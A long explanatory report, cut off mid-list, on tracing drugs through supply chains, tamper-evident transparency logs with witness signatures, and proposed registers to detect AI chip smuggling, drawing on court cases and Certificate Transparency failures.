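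In the civil case, Donnelly refused in July 2023 to unfreeze the assets of Scripts and another defendant. Safe Chain settled in February 2024 and accepted a ban on buying certain Gilead products, according to Law360's *Gilead Sciences, Inc. et al v. Safe Chain Solutions, LLC et al*. It also agreed to forfeit $2.7 million, as the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Safe Chain settles unsafe med case* reported. The first lawsuit eventually named more than 100 defendants. Gilead filed a follow-on suit in June 2024, described in its *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2024).

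### Real numbers on false products

Counterfeiters who refilled authentic HIV drug bottles with quetiapine didn't have to copy the labels, because the bottles they bought already had genuine ones. The serial numbers on those bottles would still match the manufacturer's list.

The counterfeit Ozempic pens relied on imitation labels instead. FDA warned of several hundred more fakes in April 2025, between the 2023 seizure and the December 2025 report of pens with an authentic lot number, according to the patient group ADAP Advocacy Association (2025). Publishing a fake's serial number, as FDA did in 2023, helps pharmacists find more pens from the same batch, but only after somebody has found the first. The counterfeiter can then buy another genuine pen and copy its number.

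In September 2026 prosecutors in Florida charged two men with conspiracy and smuggling. Prosecutors allege that between July 2023 and April 2024 the men obtained fake Ozempic from China, with false packaging, pen labels and needles, and sold it to American distributors at deep discounts (FDA, 2026). They allegedly continued after FDA's seizure and public warning in December 2023.

In its announcement, FDA credits its criminal investigators with assisting the case and does not mention serial numbers. The numbers clearly helped pharmacists look for fakes, but nothing in the announcement suggests that they led investigators to the two men. The steep discounts were another warning sign, as they had been with the HIV drugs.

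### Sales outside the recorded channel

A tracing system has little to offer when the seller doesn't take part. Gilead's later cases include two ways of avoiding it.

Pharmacies can sell drugs to each other through online marketplaces. In its *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2026), Gilead Sciences accuses ten pharmacies of buying used HIV medicines and reselling them this way. Only licensed pharmacies can join these marketplaces, and a buyer usually doesn't learn the seller's name until the drugs arrive. Manufacturers and regulators can't see the offers.

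A pharmacist working with Gilead bought bottles on four marketplaces. In December 2025 one seller, Pain Relief Rx of Queens, New York, supplied a bottle of Biktarvy for $1,999, about 53 percent below the list price. The bottle was dirty, had traces of a removed label and was missing its patient leaflet. Gilead looked up the serial number and found that it had sold the bottle to the distributor McKesson, which had sold it to a pharmacy in Philadelphia. The pharmacy confirmed that it had dispensed the bottle to a patient that October.

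The serial number showed where the bottle had been, but it did not stop anyone from selling it again. In the EU, the second pharmacy's scan should have triggered an alert if the first pharmacy had cancelled the number.

Gilead alleges that members of one family opened a series of pharmacies in Queens under different relatives' names, and that six of the pharmacies sold about $26 million of its drugs on a single marketplace between 2022 and 2024. Most closed within about a year. They had real licences, so a buyer who checked would have found an authorised trading partner. These are all allegations, and the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Gilead Sciences, Inc. v. Pain Relief Rx, et al* (2026) lists the case as ongoing.

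The second way is to import the drug. Gilead Sciences' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses another group of bringing in thousands of bottles meant for foreign markets and giving them to insured American patients in place of the US product. In a separate criminal case, a Florida company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2026 over a programme that offered employers' health plans cheap brand-name drugs from other countries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ScriptSourcing and CEO Plead Guilty, Others Indicted* (2026) also announced charges against a pharmacy accused of posting drugs from Canada to American consumers since at least 2021.

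When a foreign pharmacy mails a bottle directly to a patient, no American wholesaler or pharmacist receives it, so nobody is required to scan it. Better serial numbers would not change this, though customs officers might intercept the parcel or an insurer might ask where the drug came from.

### Opioid shipments that the government could see

Opioid painkillers differ because most of the pills were genuine and most shipments were on record. Manufacturers and distributors must report their sales of these drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices controlled drugs. The DEA keeps the reports in a database called ARCOS, which can show how many pills a pharmacy received and which companies supplied them.

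The public saw little of this until a court released several years of data in 2019. The Washington Post analyzed the data and found that companies shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012, with the annual total rising from 8.4 billion to 12.6 billion. Many of these pills went to patients who needed them, so the total does not measure diversion.

In 2016 the Charleston Gazette-Mail reported that wholesalers had sent nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, a West Virginia town of 392 people. That is about 23,000 pills per resident, which would be hard to justify even for a pharmacy with customers from a wide area.

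A distributor could see only its own sales. If five companies each sent a pharmacy 20,000 pills a month, each might think the order was reasonable, while the pharmacy received 100,000. The DEA could add the shipments together, but it generally got the reports after the pills had been delivered. It also had to decide how many pills were too many, and even accurate shipping records did not show whether patients needed them. The pharmacy had a licence, and doctors had written the prescriptions, some of them in clinics that sold prescriptions to almost anyone who paid.

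Distributors also made money from large orders. DEA was supposed to prevent diversion, but it also set the limits on how much manufacturers could produce. In a 2019 review, the Justice Department's inspector general found that DEA had allowed the limit for oxycodone to rise by about 400 percent between 2002 and 2013. The inspector general also criticised the agency for responding slowly to the epidemic and for making poor use of its data and its strongest enforcement powers.

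Distributors could not see each other's sales to the same customer. DEA partly fixed this in 2018, when it let them see how many other companies had recently sold a particular drug to that customer. It could have done this years earlier with data it already had.

Drug manufacturers sometimes neglect their own records too. In Life Science Leader's *How Small And Midsize Pharma Companies Can Fight Drug Diversion*, former federal prosecutor Joseph Tartakovsky writes that even large companies often have no system for checking a product's lot number against where they shipped it. Such a company may pay a rebate on a drug used in Arizona without noticing that it shipped the lot to Albania.

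### Which checks could have caught these cases

The table applies three existing checks to the cases above, on the generous assumption that each works properly and everyone uses it.

| What happened | US query to the manufacturer | EU scan at the pharmacy | Serostim-style check on the insurance claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacy resells a bottle bought back from a patient | Number matches | Alert, because the first pharmacy cancelled the number | Claim rejected, because the manufacturer shipped the bottle to another pharmacy |
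| A counterfeiter copies a real number onto a fake | Number matches | First pack passes; later ones trigger alerts | Claim rejected, except perhaps at the pharmacy that received the original |
| A foreign pharmacy posts a bottle to a patient | No query | No scan | No check, unless the insurer requires a US serial number |
| A distributor sends too many genuine opioids to a licensed pharmacy | Number matches | Pack passes | Claim accepted |

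A better check could have made the largest difference in the HIV scheme. According to the Justice Department, public and private insurers paid for the drugs that the Boyds sold. If those insurers had used each bottle's serial number to check whether the pharmacy filing the claim was the first to receive it, many of the claims should have failed. The insurers would have needed current data from manufacturers and distributors, and a quick way to correct honest mistakes. Doing this for every prescription drug would be a much bigger task than checking Serostim.

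### Deterrence, recalls and faster investigations

None of this evidence isolates the effect of tracing. Florida changed its licensing rules as well as its pedigree requirements, Serono changed its whole distribution system, and the HIV case has no comparison group of similar drugs without records. A researcher could compare drugs that received serial numbers at different times. That comparison would need a measure of diversion that doesn't depend on the records, because better tracing may lead police to more cases even as diversion falls.

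Supporters argue that tracing deters criminals because they have to create evidence against themselves. This is at least partly right, since the false pedigrees gave prosecutors a separate charge against the Boyds, and the dates inside the PDF files helped Gilead show that Safe Chain had altered one of them. But Pain Relief Rx allegedly sold its used Biktarvy two months after the Boyds' conviction. Perhaps other people gave up the trade, but court papers would not show that. Tartakovsky thinks some criminals will accept a few years in prison if the money is waiting for them afterwards, and recommends making them repay manufacturers for lost sales.

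The Medicine Maker article, written by a member of the Partnership for Safe Medicines, describes the Texas pharmacist's case as possibly the first in which the DSCSA protected patients. It also says that investigators seized more than 85,000 bottles, but Gilead gave that figure for bottles the network had sold and said it had seized thousands. The pharmacist's case is still good evidence that checking a record can protect a patient, although he checked it because of the price.

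Targeted recalls are a less disputed benefit of tracing. If a manufacturer discovers a fault in one lot, it can notify the companies that received that lot instead of every pharmacy in the country. Gilead argues that a general notice would confuse pharmacies and make them more likely to ignore the next one. Targeted notices fail when a bottle has been bought back from a patient, because the manufacturer will warn the pharmacy that first dispensed it instead of the one that has it now.

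Shabbir Imber Safdar, director of the Partnership for Safe Medicines, told the ADAP Advocacy Association that standard records stop dishonest companies from stalling investigators for weeks. Safe Chain stalled for more than five months, although it already had to keep such records. The law could require a company to answer, but Gilead still needed subpoenas and a lawsuit.

The 2026 case moved faster. Gilead's pharmacist bought the first bottles in December 2025, and the company filed its complaint on 14 April. Gilead already had several years of experience with similar schemes, so serial numbers don't fully explain the speed. The pharmacist telephoned Pain Relief Rx and two other sellers to ask for their records, reached voicemail and never heard back. Gilead could still trace the bottles because it knew which distributor had bought each one, and the distributor knew which pharmacy had bought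 it next.

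## How shared records can be made tamper-evident

Safe Chain could give a pharmacy one history of a bottle and Gilead another because it kept the records itself. Distributors could prevent this by entering every sale in one shared record, but none would want a rival to be able to rewrite it. A transparency log is designed for this situation. It is an append-only list whose keeper can't alter or remove an entry without leaving evidence that others can check.

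### From a hash chain to a tree

Suppose companies send these eight custody records to a shared log:

1. The manufacturer sells bottle 5001 to Ash.
2. Ash confirms that it has received the bottle.
3. Ash sells the bottle to Birch.
4. Birch confirms receipt.
5. Birch sells the bottle to a pharmacy.
6. The pharmacy confirms receipt.
7. The manufacturer sells bottle 5002 to Ash.
8. Ash confirms receipt.

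The simplest way to protect the list is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the new record and the hash before it. If R1 to R8 are the records and H is the hash function, the keeper calculates:

C1 = H(R1), C2 = H(C1, R2), C3 = H(C2, R3), and so on up to C8 = H(C7, R8)

If the keeper later changes R3 to show that Ash sold the bottle to somebody else, C3 and every hash after it change too. Anyone who wrote down C8 beforehand will notice. But a pharmacist who has only C8 and wants to confirm that R3 is in the chain needs C2 and all five later records. In a chain of ten million records, the pharmacist might have to download nearly all of them, including records of competing companies' sales.

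A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the pairs together, until one hash covers everything.

| Level | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Single records | L1 = H(R1), L2 = H(R2), and so on up to L8 = H(R8) |
| Pairs | L12 = H(L1, L2), L34 = H(L3, L4), L56 = H(L5, L6), L78 = H(L7, L8) |
| Groups of four | L1234 = H(L12, L34), L5678 = H(L56, L78) |
| Root | M8 = H(L1234, L5678) |

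*RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's technical specification for logs of website certificates, adds one precaution. The keeper puts a 0 byte in front of each record before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing the pair. Otherwise a cheat could present the pair L1 and L2 as a record, since the pair's hash is in the tree.

The keeper then signs a short statement, called a tree head, that gives the number of records, the time and the root. People who want to check the log need to keep only the latest tree head.

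### Inclusion and consistency proofs

Suppose the pharmacist has record R3 and a tree head containing M8. To prove that R3 is in the log, the keeper sends three hashes: L4, L12 and L5678. The pharmacist's software does the rest:

1. It calculates L3 from R3.
2. It combines L3 with L4 to get L34.
3. It combines L12 with L34 to get L1234.
4. It combines L1234 with L5678 and compares the result with M8.

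If the keeper has altered R3, the result won't match. To make it match, the keeper would have to find different data that produced the same hashes, which nobody can do in practice with a sound hash function. The pharmacist learns nothing about the other seven records except three hashes.

This inclusion proof shows that the record is in the present version of the log. A consistency proof shows that the present version still contains everything that was in an earlier one. Suppose Birch kept the tree head from the day when the log had six records. Its root was:

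M6 = H(L1234, L56)

The keeper sends Birch L1234, L56 and L78. Birch combines L1234 with L56, which should give M6. It then combines L56 with L78 to get L5678, and L1234 with L5678, which should give M8. Both calculations use the same L1234 and L56, so the first six records must be the same in both versions. If the keeper had deleted R5 in the meantime, no three hashes could give both results.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof, so a proof for a log of eight (2^3) records needs three hashes. American distributors handle roughly ten million units a day. With one record per unit, a day's log would need proofs of up to 24 hashes, because ten million is between 2^23 and 2^24. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 768 bytes. A year's log would hold about 3.65 billion records and need proofs of up to 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes. Consistency proofs are at most one hash longer.

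### Certificate Transparency

Websites already depend on logs of this kind. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, which links the bank's web address to its public key and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can normally sign a certificate for any website, so one bad authority can help an impostor pose as the bank.

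In July 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates in other organisations' names. Somebody used one of them to intercept Iranian users' connections to Google. Ben Laurie reports in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar had known about the break-in for more than a month. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar had no record of some of them. The security firm Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed the certificate authorities. DigiNotar generally kept its logs on those same servers, and somebody had tampered with the logs.

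Certificate Transparency puts the records outside the authority's control. Google launched the first certificate log in 2013, according to a timeline by Cloudflare, and the process now usually works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt.
3. The authority includes the receipts in the certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't have enough receipts.
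5. The bank, or a company it hires, reads the logs and looks for certificates in the bank's name that it never ordered.

Google's Chrome browser requires receipts from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. The receipts must come from at least two operators, and at least one of the logs must still be in good standing when the browser checks.

In the original design, a receipt is only a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. If the log fails to do so, the signed receipt is evidence of the failure, but someone has to request an inclusion proof to discover it. Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority that also runs logs, explained that newer logs add the certificate before issuing the receipt, which makes submission slightly slower.

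### Twenty-three failures

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer counted 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Ayer, who runs the log-monitoring service Cert Spotter, attributed only one failure to a security compromise. Most of the others came from database problems, overloaded systems and promised entries that the log never added.

A single wrong bit can end a log. In June 2021 Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 and calculated a root that differed from the one the log had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to one bit in the hash of one entry, probably changed by a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. The operator couldn't repair the log because it had already signed the wrong root, and changing the certificate to fit the wrong hash was computationally impossible. But no website stopped working,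 because certificates also carried receipts from other logs, as Ayer explained in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021).

This is good evidence that monitors can detect even a tiny change. It also shows that tamper-evidence makes some honest mistakes permanent. Drug companies, whose data still contains many errors, could not edit a wrong entry in a log. They would have to add a correction, and everyone's software would have to check for corrections before relying on a record.

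Two more logs failed in 2025 for ordinary technical reasons. DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log lost entries after its database became overloaded, according to *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025). *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) records that in September a bug in a program called TesseraCT put wrong data into two entries of a log run by IPng Networks, which retired the log.

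An outage in 2026 did less damage. Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*, reported that one of Sectigo's logs could not return some of its entries from 30 March to 2 April. The database's index, which the software uses to find entries, was corrupted, and Sectigo rebuilt it. The index failed again less than two weeks later, and Sectigo fixed the problem by moving the log to another machine. The log survived because its entries were undamaged.

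### Two histories from one keeper

A dishonest keeper can get around both kinds of proof by running two trees. Suppose Ash wants to sell bottle 5001 twice, to Birch and to another hypothetical wholesaler, Elm, and bribes the keeper to help. The keeper makes two versions of the log, one in which R3 is a sale to Birch and one in which it is a sale to Elm. Birch and Elm each ask for an inclusion proof and receive a valid one. The consistency proofs will also be valid, as long as the keeper always shows each company the version it saw first.

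This is a split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that it defeats their auditing methods and that users therefore have to trust each log's keeper. Birch and Elm could expose the fraud by comparing tree heads, since two signed heads with the same number of records but different roots prove that something is wrong, though not that it was intentional. In 2016, for example, a certificate log failed because its operator had used the same signing key for a test log, according to Ayer.

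*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that asking every user to compare notes with other users is hard to build and would not scale. It gives the job to witnesses, which are independent parties that sign the log's tree heads. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out how a log gets a signature:

1. The log sends the witness its new tree head and a consistency proof from the last version that the witness signed.
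2. The witness checks the log's signature and makes sure that the proof starts from the version in its own records.
3. It checks the proof. If the number of records hasn't changed, it also makes sure that the root is the same.
4. It saves the new tree head, then returns its signature and the time.

A witness that has signed the version with Birch in it will refuse to sign the one with Elm. The witness needs very little storage because it keeps only the latest tree head from each log. It doesn't read the records, so it will sign for a log full of false sales if the keeper has only added records to it.

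*Fortress* (2026) explores whether existing relationships, such as those between software publishers, vendors and users, could replace an outside noticeboard. In the drug trade, a wholesaler might send its latest tree head with every delivery. The keeper would then have to make sure no chain of deliveries ever connected Birch with Elm, which would be difficult if both supplied the same pharmacies.

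### A three-of-five rule

A pharmacist shouldn't rely on one witness, because it might be corrupt. Requiring every witness to sign is also risky, because one broken computer would keep new log entries from being accepted. A natural compromise is to have five witnesses and accept any tree head signed by at least three.

If each witness has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that three or more are corrupt is:

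10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12 percent. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three witnesses from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four.

But this is only the chance that corrupt witnesses approve a tree head by themselves, for example one that rewrites a sale all five have already seen. A split view needs only one corrupt witness. The keeper shows the Birch version to two honest witnesses and the Elm version to the other two, and the corrupt witness signs both, so each version has three signatures. The chance that at least one of the five is corrupt is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent.

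A four-of-five rule is much safer. Two versions would need eight signatures between them, so at least three of the five witnesses would have to sign both. Niels Möller worked out the general rule, that more than two-thirds of the witnesses must sign, on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project. Under this rule, a log needs at least four witnesses to keep working if it loses one.

All the figures in the table are based on a 5 percent chance that each witness is corrupt. In the first two columns of results, the keeper is dishonest. In the last column, corrupt witnesses refuse to sign.

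| Signatures required | Rewrite a record that all five have seen | Show two versions | Block new tree heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 corrupt witnesses, 0.12% | 1 corrupt witness, 23% | 3 corrupt witnesses, 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 corrupt witnesses, 0.003% | 3 corrupt witnesses, 0.12% | 2 corrupt witnesses, 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 corrupt witnesses, under 0.0001% | 5 corrupt witnesses, under 0.0001% | 1 corrupt witness, 23% |

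Even a good rule does not fully protect people who use different sets of witnesses. Suppose a pharmacist's software trusts five witnesses and the manufacturer checking for false sales trusts five others. The keeper could show each group of witnesses a different tree, and no witness would have to lie. The witness protocol does not specify how to ensure that monitors see the same version as everyone else.

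### Witnesses that fail together

These percentages depend on witnesses failing independently. Suppose all five run the same software, and there is a 1 percent chance that a bad update lets an attacker control every copy. The chance that three or more are corrupt then rises from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. Stricter rules and extra witnesses running the same software can't bring that chance below 1 percent, because the update would corrupt them all.

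The ArmoredWitness network has this weakness because one team, TrustFabric, is behind all of it. The network consists of 15 small devices kept by custodians around the world, according to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, which makes it harder to pressure the people involved. The devices' design is open to inspection and a log records their software updates, so outsiders have a chance of catching a bad update.

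Möller pointed out that if users required 8 of these 15 signatures, an attacker who controlled the log and one device could show two versions. Möller still thought 8 was a reasonable starting point, because the easiest attack was probably through the software updates, which could compromise all 15 devices as easily as one.

When Chrome began accepting the newer kind of certificate log, it required each certificate to have at least one receipt from an older kind, in case the new programs failed at the same time (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*). The IPng failure that September suggests this precaution was sensible, since any other log using TesseraCT might have had the same bug.

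A keeper's own witness shouldn't count towards the total either. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* page lists witnesses as well as logs. Those witnesses can be useful to other operators, but somebody checking one of IPng's logs gains little from a second IPng signature. Under a three-of-five rule, a dishonest keeper with one witness of its own could show two versions of the record without any other witness colluding.

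Rival wholesalers might make good witnesses for a drug log because they would not want to help each other cheat. But if they were all American, a single federal court could order every one of them to sign a false version of the log or to stop signing, however many took part. Choosing witnesses in several countries reduces this risk, provided their governments are unlikely to act together.

### Logs and permissioned blockchains

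Some participants in the drug pilots tried blockchains to get similar protection. In a permissioned blockchain, an organisation or group decides who may join, and the members' computers agree on each new batch of entries before adding it. Hashes link the batches, so members can detect a later change.

| | Transparency log with witnesses | Permissioned blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | One keeper | The members, by an agreed procedure |
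| What the others store | Each witness keeps the latest tree head | Members usually keep a copy of the whole ledger |
| Somebody sells one bottle twice | The log may contain both sales, and a monitor can find them | Members can reject the second sale |
| Somebody enters a false first sale | The log accepts it | Members accept it if it follows their rules |
| Too many participants go offline | The keeper can collect entries but can't get enough signatures | Members can't agree on new entries |

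A blockchain's main advantage is that its members can enforce a rule before an entry takes effect. A log's keeper can also do this by refusing to record a sale from anyone who isn't the current owner. If the keeper lets a second sale through, the log will contain evidence of it. For most custody records, a log gives similar protection with less work, because only the keeper and the monitors have to process every sale.

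Public blockchains such as Bitcoin don't restrict who can take part. *Contour* (2017) proposed using Bitcoin to publish records of software, and argued that this would prevent split views without anyone having to choose a set of trusted parties first. Certificate Transparency relies largely on Google to authorise logs, and a witness system has to make sure that one person isn't posing as several witnesses. Avoiding the need to choose trusted parties would be less of a benefit in the drug trade, where regulators already license the companies.

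### Five ways to have a single point of failure

A system may split one job among many companies and still depend on a single company for a different job. The table divides the problem into five parts.

| What depends on one point | What can go wrong | Protection | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | The log goes offline and nobody can record a sale | Companies use more than one log | More cost, and more systems to keep in step |
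| Integrity | The keeper alters or hides a sale | Witnesses and monitors | Honest mistakes become permanent |
| Confidentiality | A thief copies every company's sales | The log holds only hashes | Outsiders can't look for suspicious sales |
| Key custody | A thief signs in a company's name | Special hardware, or a key that several people must use together | Slower signing, and a greater risk of losing access |
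| Admission of members | One body lets in a false wholesaler or keeps out an honest one | Several bodies, and a public record of their decisions | The bodies may disagree |

The protections can work against each other. A second copy of the sales data improves availability, but it also gives a thief another place to steal from. Requiring four witness signatures instead of three makes a split view harder to create, but it also makes an outage more likely.

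The effect of an outage also depends on how often people have to query the log. In the EU's drug system, a pharmacist has to contact the national repository for every pack. With a log, Ash could send the inclusion proof and the signed tree head along with the bottle, and the pharmacist could check them offline. The check would confirm that the log contained the sale when the witnesses signed, but wouldn't reveal anything that happened later, such as a report of the bottle's theft.

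A stolen key is especially troublesome because it casts doubt on old signatures. When an attacker compromised a certificate log's key in 2020, they could have forged receipts for certificates the log had never seen. Browsers stopped treating the log as in good standing, but still counted its old receipts towards the number a certificate needs. Witnesses limit the damage because a thief can't produce their signatures with the log's key alone.

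Control over which logs are admitted is the least distributed part of Certificate Transparency. Under Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* rules, a company that applies to run logs asserts that it is independent of the existing operators. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) confirms that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recognises the logs on Chrome's list and tells operators to apply through Google. Mozilla can disqualify logs on its own, but Google still has great influence over which logs matter.

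Software can fail because it can't read the list of logs, even if the logs themselves are working. *When log list users go bad* (DeBlasio, 2025) describes Android apps from McDonald's, UPS, several banks and others that crashed as soon as people opened them, affecting tens of millions of users. The apps used a free library, maintained by one person in his spare time, that downloaded Chrome's list whenever an app started and crashed if the list was in an unexpected format. The same library had crashed in 2022 after Chrome changed the format.

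Chrome itself does the opposite. If it can't get a fresh list for 70 days, it stops checking for receipts, so people can still reach websites but lose this protection. A drug register would face the same choice between access and protection when its list of licensed companies was out of date.

### False, missing and misplaced records

Like a digital signature, a log can't make a false record true. If Cedar enters its invented purchase from the manufacturer, every witness will still sign. Laurie and colleagues similarly note that logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but they let the people it affects find out.

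The people affected by a false record can catch it only if they know what really happened. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, and a drug manufacturer knows which wholesalers it supplied. In the HIV case, Safe Chain's second pedigree named the distributor Drogueria Betances as the seller of bottles it had never handled. If companies had been required to put pedigrees in a log, Drogueria Betances could have searched for its own name and found the false sale. It might have done so before any patient received a bottle, but only if it checked every day, and somebody would still have had to act on its report.

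A log also can't contain a sale that nobody reports. Certificate authorities have a strong reason to report, because browsers reject certificates without receipts. Certificates that no browser needed to accept, such as those made for testing, could still go unlogged. DigiCert began logging all its public certificates, including test ones, only in June 2026, to comply with Chrome's rules. A pharmacist could likewise refuse any bottle without a proof, but the seller of a smuggled bottle will look for a buyer who doesn't ask for one.

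A log also doesn't strengthen the binding between a number and a bottle. If Ash moves the label from bottle 5001 to another bottle, the inclusion proof will still be valid.

### Keeping sales secret

Certificate logs are public. Most drug distributors would not accept a public log of their sales, because anyone could read it to learn who supplies a competitor, how much that competitor buys and when it runs short. The simplest remedy is to put only the hash of each sale record in the log. When an investigator asks about a bottle, the seller shows the record of that one sale with its inclusion proof, and the investigator can confirm that nobody has changed the record since the sale.

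Someone can sometimes work out a record from its plain hash, though. Suppose a competitor knows that Ash sold bottle 5001 in March and wants to find out who bought it. With 6,500 wholesalers and 31 possible dates, there are about 200,000 possible records. An ordinary computer can hash them all in about a second and check which hash is in the log. Ash can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it. The competitor would then have to guess that number too, which is hopeless. Ash can still reveal the number to an investigator when necessary.

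The number and timing of the entries still show how busy Ash is. Ash could hide this by building its own small tree of the day's sales and sending only the root to the shared log. If Ash made 5,000 sales that day, a proof for one of them would need up to 13 hashes from its own tree and up to 24 from a shared log of ten million entries, or about 1.2 kilobytes in total.

Messaging services have a related problem, because their users need to look up each other's public keys without being able to download the whole customer list. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) is a draft internet standard for such directories, and iMessage and WhatsApp already have logs for this purpose. Commonly, the directory's keeper uses a secret key to turn each name into a random-looking position in a tree. The keeper can then prove that the position is correct without revealing the secret key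 or anybody else's entry.

A drug register could use a serial number in place of a name. Bottle 5001 would have only one position in the tree, so the keeper could not list Birch as its owner in one place and Elm in another. A pharmacist who asked about bottle 5001 would learn nothing about bottle 5002. Unless the seller supplied the proof with the goods, the keeper would still see every question, which could reveal what a pharmacy was buying.

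This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find fraud. Drogueria Betances could not have searched for its name in a list of hashes. Chrome doesn't let certificate authorities hide website names in the logs, because attackers and untrustworthy authorities could hide their certificates in the same way. A drug register could compromise by letting each company see every entry that names it and letting FDA demand the rest. But if Ash's log entry is only a hash and Ash says it has lost the record or the random number, FDA can prove that the entry exists but can't read it.

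## Registers of AI chips and the smuggling they must detect

A log could protect records of AI chips as well as records of medicine, but someone must first report the sales. American drug companies must keep data on every prescription medicine they buy or sell. Companies that make, resell and use AI chips keep records for their own use, but no US law yet makes them report each change of owner to a common register.

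### From the designer to the data centre

Designers such as Nvidia own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, and sell the finished chips to companies that build servers. The table shows the path of a hypothetical chip, number 9001, which ends up in server 300. It describes common practice, but details vary by company.

| Company | What it does | What it normally records |
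|---|---|---|
| Foundry and packaging firms | Make the chip, test it and join it to its memory | The production batch, the test results and the number of working chips |
| Designer | Sells the chip | Chip 9001 and the server maker that bought it |
| Server maker | Mounts chips in a server, often eight at a time | The numbers of the chips in server 300, and the server's buyer |
| Distributor | Sells the server | Server 300 and its buyer, but seldom the chips inside |
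| Data centre | Runs the server | Where server 300 stands, for maintenance |

Each company in the AI chip supply chain knows its own supplier and customer, as drug companies do under the DSCSA. But FDA can require every company in the drug supply chain to answer its questions, and that chain ends at a US-licensed pharmacy. A data centre abroad can sell a server to a dealer without telling anyone. Nvidia has repeatedly said that it can't see where its hardware goes after it leaves authorised channels, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

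Someone who reads only the number on a server has to infer which chips are inside, just as someone who scans a sealed case of medicine has to infer which packs it holds. The server maker's list of chips can also go out of date, for example when a technician replaces a broken chip 9001 with chip 9009. If nobody reports the repair, an inspector who opens the server will find chip 9001 missing, just as if it had been stolen.

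### Proposals for a register

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for governments to check that nobody is breaking agreed rules on training large AI models. Chips would occasionally save traces of the models they were training, and developers would keep records that explained those traces. Governments would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of chips without inspectors knowing. The register would have to cover chips in every participating country, because a training run could break the rules whether it took place in Virginia or Malaysia.

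The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has proposed a register with the narrower purpose of helping to stop chip smuggling to China. For this, officials would mainly need to know who holds the exported chips, and inspectors would need to be able to visit them.

Governments could compare either register with the number of chips produced. This is more practical than it would be with medicines, because very few foundries can make advanced AI chips. The sum is:

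chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips in stock − chips with registered owners − chips scrapped

Suppose a foundry has made 100,000 chips of one type. Companies have 6,000 in stock, registered owners have 91,000, and 1,000 have been scrapped. That leaves 2,000 unaccounted for. Comparing these totals with the foundry's output could expose a theft from a warehouse, or a distributor that sold chips without reporting them. But if a registered owner secretly resold its chips to a smuggler, the register would still count them among the 91,000.

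### How many chips smugglers move

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 CNAS report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their sales, so the estimate is a judgement from public evidence.

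Another method is to add up the criminal cases. Prosecutors in Florida allege that one group used a shell company in Tampa to buy chips and exported 400 of them through Thailand and Malaysia. Courthouse News reports that the group received more than $3.89 million from China, or a little under $10,000 per chip. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and ship them through Thailand. In early October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China.

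In the largest of these cases, prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). They haven't published the number of chips. If a server with eight chips cost $300,000, the money would have bought about 8,300 servers containing 67,000 chips. At $450,000 per server, it would have bought about 44,000 chips.

Even the lower figure would be large compared with the CNAS median, although the alleged purchases were spread over 2024 and 2025. It would also be an upper limit for this one channel, since prosecutors give the $2.5 billion as the value of the sales and don't say how much of it reached China. The total from all criminal cases, by contrast, undercounts smuggling because it leaves out smugglers the police haven't caught. It will also rise if the police investigate more, even if smuggling falls.

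### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of Supermicro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives the prosecution's account of the scheme. Each step is an allegation:

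1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls only Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
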